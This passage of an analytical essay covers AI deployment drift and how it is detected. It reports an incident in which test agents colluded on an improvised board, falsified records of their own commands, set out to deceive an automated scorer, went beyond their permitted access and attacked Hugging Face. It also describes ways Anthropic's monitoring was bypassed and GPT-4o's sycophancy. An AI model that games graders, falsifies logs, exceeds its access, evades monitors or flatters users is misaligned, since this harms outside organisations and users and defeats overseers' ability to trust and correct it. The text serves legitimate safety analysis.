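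Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises with the company's permission. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised board. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

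The test measured hacking skill and was not designed to check for good conduct. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. The company had also missed or failed to act on several warning signs, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and from Wijk and colleagues.

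| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | One agent in a training run left a note in a shared software store asking for a missing file; others found such notes and added their own | |
| 26 May | Agents used information from the notes to reach the internet | Around this time, an internal team at OpenAI observed the notes and some forbidden internet access |
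| 27 June | Agents in a security test scanned the internal network | Responders linked this to the test and to the improvised board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy traffic from agents made the store unavailable | Responders found that agents had taken control of the store, replaced it with a fresh one, which erased the messages, and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | New agents built new boards and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
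| 19–20 July | Agents gained wide access to OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to investigate, connect its agents to the attack and stop the test |

OpenAI understood what had happened 69 days after the first note. Staff had seen parts of the problem at least three times before then, but in early July the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. That monitoring had previously focused on the use of models for coding inside the company. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. By 25 July it had also stopped all training and use of the internal model.

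### How messages changed what other agents did

The clearest example of an output becoming an input is a handover between two agents. The agent that started the main board had a task that could not be solved in the intended way, and its first message asked for ideas. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget found the board, and the first agent sent it a file of findings.

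The agents on the board had already worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they had wrongly concluded from the research paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI ran no such check. The belief began as an unchecked claim in one agent's notes. The second agent inherited it and set hundreds of others to work on ways to deceive the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that project, mainly because agents hoped to find information there about how the scorer worked.

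Wijk and colleagues estimate that while the second agent was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. They picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced to the second agent.

Several other findings suggest that messages changed behaviour:

- Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it. Participation had been about 20% before one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers.
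- At least three agents appear to have separately found ways to falsify the record of their own commands, and their methods did not catch on. When another agent posted a ready-made version with instructions, others copied it, and at least 96 transcripts contain falsified entries. The investigators reconstructed the timing and are not certain of the order.
- Some agents took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because others asked them to. One had a large budget left and hesitated, then agreed after other agents urged it to go ahead.
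- One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Messages could also restrain agents. An agent that had gained access to somebody's email considered writing to a researcher to ask for a private dataset, and it raised the idea on the board. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent dropped the plan. Such restraint was rare. Agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, but these doubts seldom limited what they did. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

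### Would the agents have misbehaved without the board?

Many of the agents would probably have misbehaved anyway, because their tasks pushed them towards it. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. The board therefore attracted agents that had already failed by legitimate means and were looking for other ways to succeed, so the 90% figure is a poor guide to how an ordinary agent would respond to the same messages.

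The agents' stated reasons support the same conclusion. An AI model analysed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and could assign each more than one motive. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. Only 25 were acting on an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or repaying a favour. But an agent could want information about the scorer for its own use and still have learned from the board to look on Hugging Face.

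The replacement of the software store comes closest to the missing experiment with fresh copies. On 6 July OpenAI erased every message that earlier agents had left there. It launched new agents the next evening, and within about 20 hours some of them were passing messages again. If the earlier messages had been the whole cause, the new agents should have behaved well for longer, so their tendency to look for one another had to come from the weights and the situation.

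OpenAI attributes that inclination to training. It trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes that some of them generalised this to improvised channels. In rare cases during training, one agent left a note in a shared place, perhaps only as a reminder to itself, and another found it and inferred that other agents were present. Training then reinforced this behaviour. In one run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly level, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

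OpenAI attributes the incident to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. It adds that the message board took the models outside their normal training conditions, because agents with separate tasks were working together through a channel that nobody had provided. This fits the definition of self-induced drift, although each agent's inputs came mostly from other agents' outputs. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents together achieved several things that even a long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. Without the board, OpenAI would probably have had many separate attempts to cheat and perhaps a few intrusions, rather than hundreds of agents pursuing one target for days.

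An experiment after the incident shows how much the agents' conduct depended on their inputs. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions that its paying customers get, and the agents' tendency to break into outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in preliminary trials. This supports the company's view that its products are safer than the test agents. But the trials compare what agents are told at the start, and don't show whether an agent would still follow the instructions after two days of reading a busy board.

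The incident also undermines failure rates calculated from tests, because the rule of three holds only if the tests are independent. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of runs in parallel, and the agents in many of them were reading one another's messages. The failure rate from such a batch does not describe an agent working alone or a separate group of 1,200. Properly isolating every run would give a valid rate for lone agents, but it would not show what they do once they can find each other, as copies of one office agent might through a shared supplier database.

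The details of this account may be unreliable. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model was involved in the incident, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators could not question the internal model, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. They believe, however, that their transcripts cover over 90% of the activity on the main board.

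### What has come out since August

Reporting from October 2026 puts more of the blame on how OpenAI scored the test. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article based on reporting by Fortune and The New York Times, describes an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors. An agent that could not solve its task got the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating, so it lost nothing by trying to cheat. Knox thinks this was probably one of the reasons for the behaviour. The same incentive would apply to an agent with nothing in its context but the task, which favours the view that the drift accompanied and enlarged the misbehaviour.

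The article also reports an experiment in which Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting known loopholes. The model then became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in a security exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers. This too was an effect of training, not of accumulated messages.

Financiarul reported that the agents attacked Hugging Face to hide their cheating. Wijk and colleagues instead found that the agents were eager to deceive the automated scorer but reasoned only rarely and weakly about hiding anything from people. Their account carries more weight because they read the agents' reasoning directly, though it is limited by their reliance on AI for most of the analysis.

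Financiarul also cites Fortune's count of more than 100 incidents in which agents from major laboratories left the environments meant to contain them and attacked outside organisations. The count does not show how many involved an agent acting on text that it or other agents had written. Wijk and colleagues mention that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.

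## Is the drift slow and visible enough to catch?

People noticed the failures at xAI and OpenAI and stopped them. A defender of pre-deployment testing can therefore reply that tests need not cover every input a system will receive, provided that drift is slow and visible enough for operators to correct it before it does much damage. This reply challenges the argument's fourth premise, that a system reaches bad inputs before anyone steps in. If it is right, serious harm, the fifth premise, is also less likely.

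### The reply at its strongest

Part of the reply concerns how AI improves. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general capabilities will grow without large jumps as computing power, research effort and data increase. The paper calls this approximate continuity. If it holds, developers can extrapolate from current models and build monitoring and containment before models gain the abilities that require them. The approach can tolerate sudden improvements if they are rare, stay within narrow skills, and don't take a model from completely unable to reliably able in one step.

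The evidence for continuity is fairly good. Prior work predicted scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in computing power. Single tasks are less predictable, but a literature search found only a few on which models jumped from chance to above 90%. In both examples given, training compute had grown roughly tenfold or more.

With iterative deployment, developers can also release a system in limited, monitored stages and fix the problems they find before the next stage, as OpenAI did when it paused its long-running model. Wider use helps detection, because thousands of users are likely to find a capability that the company missed.

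Small failures should come before large ones, if only because opportunities for them are more common. The office agent will handle many bills slightly above its approval limit before it handles one that could ruin the company, so a bad habit about split payments should show up first in sums the company can afford to lose.

The evidence will also be on file. A deployed agent leaves logs of its commands and its notes, including the ninetieth-day notes that testers could not get in advance. Correction can be cheap as well. While the weights stay fixed, the drift lies only in what the agent reads, so an operator who deletes the line about split payments has largely restored the tested conditions. (This is harder once the agent has rewritten company guidelines that forty people follow.)

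Approximate continuity doesn't establish all of this. It concerns the abilities of successive models, but the office agent's notes can change its behaviour without a new model. It also doesn't guarantee anything about calendar time. The researchers think automated research could speed up progress so much that people would have very little time to react. The reply therefore also depends on monitors and the people behind them being faster than the drift.

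### An illustrative race between drift and detection

A simple model with invented numbers shows what that claim requires. On day 0, one in a million of an agent's trajectories contains a bad input, and this share doubles every day. A bad input leads to misbehaviour 10% of the time, and monitoring catches half of the misbehaviour.

With a million trajectories a day, the expected number of catches on day *t* is

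1,000,000 × 0.000001 × 2^*t* × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 × 2^*t*.

The expected number of catches adds up to 0.75 by the end of day 3 and 1.55 by the end of day 4. The developer can expect its first catch by about day 4, when 16 inputs in a million are bad. The share of bad inputs doesn't reach 1% until about day 13. The chance that the developer has still caught nothing by the end of day 6 is about 1 in 570.

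A developer with 1,000 trajectories a day needs a share a thousand times higher to get as many catches, which takes ten more doublings. It can expect its first catch by about day 14, roughly when the share passes 1%. At the end of day 13 there is still a 44% chance that it has caught nothing.

Scale therefore speeds up detection as well as harm. In this model, the number of failures before the first catch doesn't depend on scale. If a monitor catches each failure with probability one half, the first catch comes on average at the second failure, whether failures arrive every minute or every month.

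The doubling time affects how much warning each developer gets. The table gives the time by which the expected number of catches reaches one.

| Share of bad inputs doubles every | First catch with 1,000,000 trajectories a day | First catch with 1,000 a day | Share reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week | Day 11 | Day 77 | Day 93 |
| Day | Day 4 | Day 14 | Day 13 |
| Hour | Hour 8 | Hour 18 | Hour 13 |

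Under weekly doubling, even the small developer has more than two weeks to spare. Under hourly doubling, about a quarter of the small developer's inputs are bad before it can expect to catch any, and the large developer has five hours between its first catch and the 1% mark. Five hours is enough for an automatic shutdown, but not for a manual one if nobody reads the alert until Monday.

The model so far assumes that the first catch ends the drift, and this is its weakest assumption. Suppose the large developer's monitor raises an alert on day 4 and nobody acts on it for a week. By the end of day 11, about 410 trajectories have gone wrong, compared with two or three if the developer had stopped everything at the first catch. If one misbehaviour in a hundred is serious, the delay raises the chance of a serious failure from about 2% to about 98%. Small failures come first in both cases, but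 they help only if the developer reacts to them quickly.

If the first failure is irreversible, even a prompt alert comes too late. A monitor helps only if it blocks the action beforehand, and one that blocks half of all misbehaviour would let the first failure through half the time, whatever the doubling time or number of trajectories. The large developer is worse off here, because it should expect its first misbehaviour by about day 3, compared with about day 13 for the small one. Slower drift still gives people longer to find the problem in other ways, such as reading the notes.

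A staged release can give developers more time to respond if drift depends on how long each agent has been running. A pilot with a few hundred agents, started two months before the general release, would reach the sixtieth-day notes two months before the other agents do. The pilot has to keep running, though. Jones and colleagues note that beta-test data can partly correct for a difference between testing and use, but not for changes over time. A pilot also reveals little about drift that requires many agents, such as habits they pass to one another through a shared supplier database.

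### How well monitoring works in practice

The assumed catch rate is close to measured rates. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in METR's tests, letting monitors read an agent's reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%. In the race, going from 50% to 80% brings the first catch forward by about two-thirds of a day, which is far less than the time lost if the alert goes unread for a week.

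Charnock and colleagues ask not only how accurate monitoring is, but also whether it covers the activity that matters and whether alerts reach somebody in time. Even monitoring with high average coverage will miss drift that happens in the part it doesn't cover. OpenAI reported that monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its traffic, yet its monitors of written reasoning did not run on the security tests from which agents attacked Hugging Face.

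Review can also fail. Monitoring often runs after the event, so harm may occur before anyone looks. Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages of its monitoring, and that it occasionally changes its filters without checking how many real problems the new ones miss. OpenAI's staff had seen the agents' notes about eight weeks before the company stopped the test.

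False alarms make delay more likely. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) describes an experiment with 40 programs that OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote to play the video game Seaquest. The researchers asked Codex to write a monitor for each program to detect its failures. The monitors missed 25% of failures and raised alarms on 0.8% of normal episodes. Tripling the budget didn't improve them.

The researchers also told the agent to record every kind of object and the range of every number in the game's observations. The aim is close to what an operator would want against drift, which is to detect anything unfamiliar. The resulting monitors missed no failures, but they raised alarms on 99.8% of normal episodes. Telling the agent to keep only the ranges that also held on fresh normal episodes lowered that figure to 99.6%. Game-playing programs differ greatly from office agents, but an office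 agent whose notes are new every morning would probably set off such a detector every morning.

At a million trajectories a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.8% produces 8,000 false alarms a day, and on day 4 of the race about one real alert would be mixed in with them. If the company's reviewers can read 80 alarms a day, chosen at random, it should expect its first confirmed catch on about day 10, by which time about 200 trajectories have gone wrong. The small developer has eight false alarms a day and can read them all. Running more trajectories speeds up detection only if the company's capacity to review alarms grows too.

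Monitors also tend to find the problems their designers thought of. In *Hodoscope* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 rated a problematic agent action as not suspicious when asked to judge it. *Hodoscope* instead lets people look for unusual patterns across many actions without fixing the categories of misbehaviour beforehand. Using this method, researchers found that five models had inflated scores on a coding benchmark because its version history let agents recover the correct answers. Adding examples of such discoveries to the instructions of weaker AI judges improved their ability to tell bad behaviour from good by up to 6.5 points on a standard 100-point scale. This approach suits drift, which by definition produces inputs nobody tested.

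Charnock and colleagues propose checking all this through embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents comparable to that of its own employees. In the first one, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. The monitoring missed calls to subagents, the helper agents that an agent launches. Changing one setting also made an agent's traffic look as if it came from different software, so it bypassed monitoring altogether. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

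The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such assessments. Charnock and colleagues recommend running them continuously, with detailed public reports at least quarterly, because monitoring practices change with how companies use their agents, and findings soon go out of date. The work is expensive. In the Hugging Face investigation, using AI to analyze the transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries cost roughly $400,000.

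Embedded assessments would improve the chance of catching drift in time where they take place, but the proposal mainly covers agents that developers use internally. The office agent works for thousands of customers, and its notes and payments are in those customers' systems. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could also sample outside traffic, but the developer may not hold the records needed to spot a split payment.

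### Drift that gives little warning

The race assumed that bad inputs become more common at a steady pace, and that each failure is recognisable as one. Behaviour can also change suddenly at a threshold. Suppose the office agent ignores the line about split payments while its notes contain fewer than 60 examples of successful splits, and follows it after that. If a million companies start using the agent on the same day and each agent adds one example a day, nothing happens for two months, and then all the agents reach the threshold together. If each now goes wrong on 5% of its mornings, 50,000 fail on the first day. Monitoring would catch one almost immediately, but there would have been no small failures beforehand to learn from. Staggered start dates would restore the warning, because the oldest deployments would fail first.

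*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls threshold effects the most convincing argument for sudden jumps in general capability, but predicts that their impact will be small because thresholds are common in other technologies and discontinuous progress is rare. A narrow change in behaviour can be dangerous without such a jump. For example, most agents on OpenAI's message board joined the attack after one of them showed that it was possible. The paper also describes how a deployed model can change quickly. Somebody outside the company may discover a technique that gets much more out of the model through ordinary access, suddenly giving users abilities that never went through safety testing. An agent that writes down what works could discover such a technique for itself.

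Failures can also be spread so thinly that no single user sees one. If the office agent came to choose one of two equally good suppliers 51% of the time instead of 50%, it would take about 10,000 choices to distinguish this from chance with reasonable confidence. A company that makes ten such choices a day would need almost three years. A developer that pooled the records of a thousand similar companies could do it in a day, but it would have to hold those records and think to check supplier choices. Charnock and colleagues cite research suggesting that models can influence users in systematic ways that are hard to detect from single conversations. One remedy they describe is to have AI graders score very large numbers of transcripts, track the overall rates, and have people read a small sample.

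A capable system might also hide its conduct, which would weaken monitoring whether or not its inputs had drifted.

### When the records agree with the drift

The reply that drift is slow and visible enough to catch is weakest when a loop produces its own supporting evidence. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. Officers find crime only where they go, and the software uses what they find to decide where to send them the next day.

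The model is an urn of coloured balls. A town has one officer and two regions, A and B, each with its own colour. Every day, someone draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching region and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn. The mix of colours represents the software's estimate of where crime happens.

If both regions have the same crime rate, the mix settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and early luck, so it doesn't show that the regions are alike. If the rates differ, the outcome is worse. With a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and 11% on a visit to B, a fair allocation would send the officer to B about 52% of the time, but the model tends towards sending the officer there every day. Each region gains balls in proportion to its crime rate multiplied by its current share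 of the visits, so B's share tends to keep growing.

This drift can be extremely slow. If there are equal numbers of A and B balls at the start and the rates are this close, the number of B balls has to grow by a factor of about a hundred billion before they outnumber the A balls ten to one. Time alone would not help anyone notice, because each day's records support the current allocation. Anyone who checks the software against its own data will find that most recorded crime is where the software sent the officer.

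Independent information greatly reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. Residents also report crimes, and their reports don't depend on where the officer went. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for the long-run allocation of visits when both kinds of data count. In the example, region A should get about 48% of visits. It gets 9% if residents' reports carry 1% of the weight, 38% if they carry 10%, and 46% if they carry half.

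Ensign and colleagues propose discounting data in proportion to the system's part in producing it. If the software sends police to a region 90% of the time, it should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there. In simulations with crime data from Oakland, this brought the urn model close to the right allocation. It had a similar effect on PredPol, a commercial policing product, though the results remained noisy. The simulations assumed that both discovered and reported crimes match the true rates, which the researchers concede is doubtful.

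The office agent could easily build such a loop. Suppose it spot-checks invoices, choosing suppliers by how many errors it has found with them before. Its notes will fill up with errors from a few suppliers, and a manager who audits the notes will think the checks are well aimed. A bank statement or a complaint from a neglected supplier would be equivalent to a resident's report.

Monitoring can have the same problem. If reviewers focus on the kinds of session that raised alarms in the past, they will find more problems there and fewer elsewhere, whatever the true distribution. A developer can guard against this by always reviewing some randomly chosen sessions. The logs on which the reply is based are therefore weaker evidence when the agent or the monitor decided what went into them.

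### What a clean record says about the next system

Seeing no drift in several generations of a system may not be enough to show that the next one is safe. Mallen, the Redwood Research researcher who warned about deployment-time spread, calls this inference a simple continuity argument and doubts that it will be enough. It would be somewhat reasonable if past deployments were representative of the next one. But Mallen expects better planning, reliability, hacking and concealment to make dangerous spread possible. If so, a record from systems that lacked those abilities is weak evidence about one that has them.

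Mallen also questions a natural defence of the argument, the claim that an AI drifting into misalignment has not planned when to begin, so its first attempts should come at random times and most should fail visibly. Mallen replies that a misaligned AI may not try when it has no good opportunity, which would concentrate attempts at the times when they could succeed.

How much assurance a clean record gives depends on the kind of failure. Suppose a developer has 100 million clean trajectories and its monitors catch half of all misbehaviour. By the rule of three, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 6 in 100 million. If the next system fails at most a hundred times as often, its rate is still below about 6 in a million, so a long record can remain reassuring after a moderate change. But Mallen's objection holds for anything the old system was unable to do, such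 as keeping a copy of itself running against its developer's efforts, because the old rate was zero and multiplying it can't give a limit for the new one.

A record of attempts is more useful than a record of harm, because a system can try to do something before it is able to succeed. Mallen concedes in a footnote that systems whose aims are limited to the current task may take more risks, because they can't wait for a better moment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were of this type, and they left traces weeks before the attack. For such systems, the evidence favours the view that visible attempts come before harm. OpenAI's record is no longer clean after the attack, so a developer arguing from continuity would have to explain why a stronger model would not do the same.

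Google DeepMind's version of continuity is less exposed to the objection because it relies on measured capabilities rather than an absence of accidents. Developers are supposed to find out what a system could do and prepare for a little more. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. This suggests that, at that time, small failures would have come before large ones.

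METR also expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and it tentatively planned its next assessment for late 2026. The attack on Hugging Face came in July, between the two assessments. Measured continuity protects a developer only if the developer measures abilities more often than they change.

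## Does retraining correct the drift or feed it?

A developer that finds drift in time can stop the system, delete its notes, or retrain the model on data gathered in use, so that the inputs missing from its tests become part of its training. DAgger takes the retraining approach, with an expert labelling the situations that the learner reaches by itself. But few developers have an expert to label everything a deployed system does, so they use sources such as users' ratings, customers' behaviour or the system's own logs, all of which the system has already influenced. Retraining may then fit the model more closely to data that it has distorted.

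### When retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this loop its standard mathematical form. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using that model. In repeated retraining, each new model is the one with the lowest average loss, or error score, on the data that the previous model brought about. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on its own data gives back the same model. Whether retraining reaches such a model depends on three quantities:

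- Sensitivity (ε) limits how far the data move when the model changes. If the parameters of two models are a distance *d* apart, their data distributions are at most ε*d* apart. The distance between distributions is the least average distance by which someone would have to move the points of one to turn it into the other.
- Smoothness (β) limits how abruptly the slope of the loss changes. If the parameters or a data point move by *d*, the slope changes by at most β*d*.
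- Strong convexity (γ) is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. The larger γ is, the harder it is for a change in the data to shift the best model.

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges on a single stable model from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ, so when this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds remove at least 99.9% of the distance. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to settle if the loss is not smooth, if it is not strongly convex, or if ε reaches γ/β.

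### An example with one number

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes a video platform that predicts how long people will watch and promotes the videos with high predictions, which people then watch for longer. Suppose, in a simplified version, that people left alone would watch for one hour a day, and that each hour the model predicts adds *s* hours. If the model predicts θ, the average in the data is 1 + *s*θ. The developer starts with a prediction of 0 and resets it to the latest average in each round of retraining.

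If the developer uses squared error, β and γ are equal and the sensitivity is *s*, so the theorem guarantees convergence when *s* is below 1.

| Round | Model's prediction, *s* = 0.5 | Average it then produces | Model's prediction, *s* = 1.2 | Average it then produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.2 | 3.64 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 3.64 | 5.37 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 1.999 | 25.96 | 32.15 |

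With *s* = 0.5, the model settles at 2, because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. It then predicts the average correctly, although people would watch only half as much without the model. As it approaches 2, its error halves every round, so a developer who tracks accuracy would see steady improvement.

With *s* = 1.2, the error grows every round, and by round 10 the model predicts about 26 hours of viewing a day. A real platform would reach some outside limit long before that. So strong feedback is easier to notice than weak feedback, at least in this example.

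A developer who has kept the earlier models can also measure the strength of the feedback, *s*. Hardt shows that three successive models are enough. When *s* = 1.2, the predictions 1, 2.2 and 3.64 rise by 1.2 and then by 1.44, and the ratio of these rises is *s*. Subtracting 1.2 times the first prediction from the second leaves 1, the average without any feedback. This works only while *s* and the underlying behaviour stay constant. If people's habits are changing for other reasons, the ratio no longer isolates the model's influence.

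Hardt also shows that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge however strong the feedback is. With *s* = 1.2 and a penalty that halves each new prediction, successive models predict 0.5, 0.8 and 0.98 hours, and the predictions settle at 1.25. People then watch for 2.5 hours, twice as long as predicted. According to Hardt, if the feedback is equally strong for every video, retraining ends up ordering the videos by quality, even though the predicted watch times are wrong.

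### Why a stable model can still be a bad one

The stable model need not have the lowest error on the data it brings about. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose odds depend on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the model forecasts 50%, and the chance of heads rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point added to the forecast (ε = 0.2). Retraining settles on a forecast of 75%, which is then correct. A forecast of 83% has a slightly lower average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, because the more biased coin is easier to predict.

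Repeated retraining does not find this better-scoring model because it treats each round's data as given. A developer could find it by trying many models in use and keeping the one with the best results. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, population-based training revealed the same type of incentive.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* goes further, proving that in some problems retraining converges, as the theorem guarantees, on the model with the *highest* error on the data it induces. Convergence is therefore weak evidence that the loop has done no harm.

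The sensitivity condition is also demanding. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the restrictions on a model's influence "necessary in theory, yet patently false in practice". Many people act on a prediction only when it passes a threshold, so a tiny change in the model can cause a large change in the data. Suppose doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk is at least 50%, treatment always works, and untreated patients always fall ill. If the model predicts illness for everyone, all patients are treated and stay healthy, so the retrained model predicts health. Nobody is then treated, everyone falls ill, and the next model predicts illness again.

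Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by choosing at random among several models. They prove that, however the models affect the world, some mixture is always stable, meaning that no single model would have done better on the pooled data. In the medical example, one stable mixture chooses with equal probability between a forecast of 50% and one just below it, but half the patients still go untreated. Their method also needs far fewer deployments than earlier methods, which matters because a large platform may be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

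### How far the theory applies to language models

The convergence theorem does not cover language models directly, because their loss is not strongly convex in their weights. Very different weights can produce equally good models. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly addresses this by assuming that the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its weights.

The basic framework also assumes that the environment responds to every model as if it were the first one deployed, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. The office agent does not fit this assumption, because on the ninetieth day the same weights receive ninety days of notes. Drift through notes can happen between two rounds of retraining, and a developer who measures only the effect of each new model will miss it.

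The loop itself does carry over to self-evolving language models. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes how an update to such a model can change its future training data as well as its predictions. It adds that uncertainty passes through the loop, so an estimation error in one round affects the data used in the next.

Hardt's result for models trained partly on their predecessors' text is more encouraging. If a fixed share of each round's training text is real, the gap between the model and real text shrinks by that share every round. With 10% real text, it falls to a tenth of its original size in 22 rounds. If the developer instead keeps all the earlier text and adds new text in the same proportions, the gap still closes, but takes billions of rounds to fall to a tenth. These results assume unlimited data and a model that fits its training text perfectly.

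Hardt uses "stable signal" for the part of the data that does not depend on the model, and his theorems show that retraining recovers it. Whether that is good depends on the signal. The signal in text is what people write, while the signal for an assistant trained on approval is what people approve of. If they consistently prefer agreement, retraining will recover that preference too. The theorems do not guarantee that the stable signal matches what the developer wants.

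### How an update made GPT-4o flatter its users

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. An update made it sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, it trains a model on ideal responses and then uses reinforcement learning, which rates the model's answers and makes highly rated ones more likely. The ratings combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

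The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, so people's reactions to the assistant's earlier replies helped train the next version. It also changed memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks it probably amplified the shift. In some cases a user's stored memories made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that this was widespread.

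OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem for several reasons:

- The evaluations run on fixed datasets generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI was studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, in research that had not yet become part of the release process.
- The safety evaluations that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users.
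- In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI had to choose between the good numbers and the testers' unease. It released the update, and later called that the wrong decision.

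The A/B tests were a poor check on this fault because they also measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If approval had pushed the model towards flattery, a test based on approval would count the flattery as an improvement. The predictive policing software had the same weakness, since its own records appeared to confirm its allocations.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began releasing the update |
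| Friday 25 April | It completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | It concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night changed the system prompt to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| 29 April and 2 May | It published two explanations |

The earlier explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to let more people try updates before release. In the later explanation, it said it would treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release even when the A/B tests looked good, and would add sycophancy to its release evaluations. OpenAI had not announced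 the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle.

The case is good evidence that feedback from deployment can make a model worse while the usual measures improve. It is weaker evidence about a loop in which each version is trained on feedback about the last. OpenAI described its account as an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with the same update without the feedback signal. The flattery also came from weights changed in one update and appeared within days, without prolonged use of the new model. The loop might have continued if OpenAI had trained the next version on ratings of the flattering one.

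OpenAI also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Flattery does more damage in such conversations than in requests for spreadsheet help. A tester using the previous year's mix of conversations would have underestimated the harm, even with a perfect measure of sycophancy.

### Models that learn which users to manipulate

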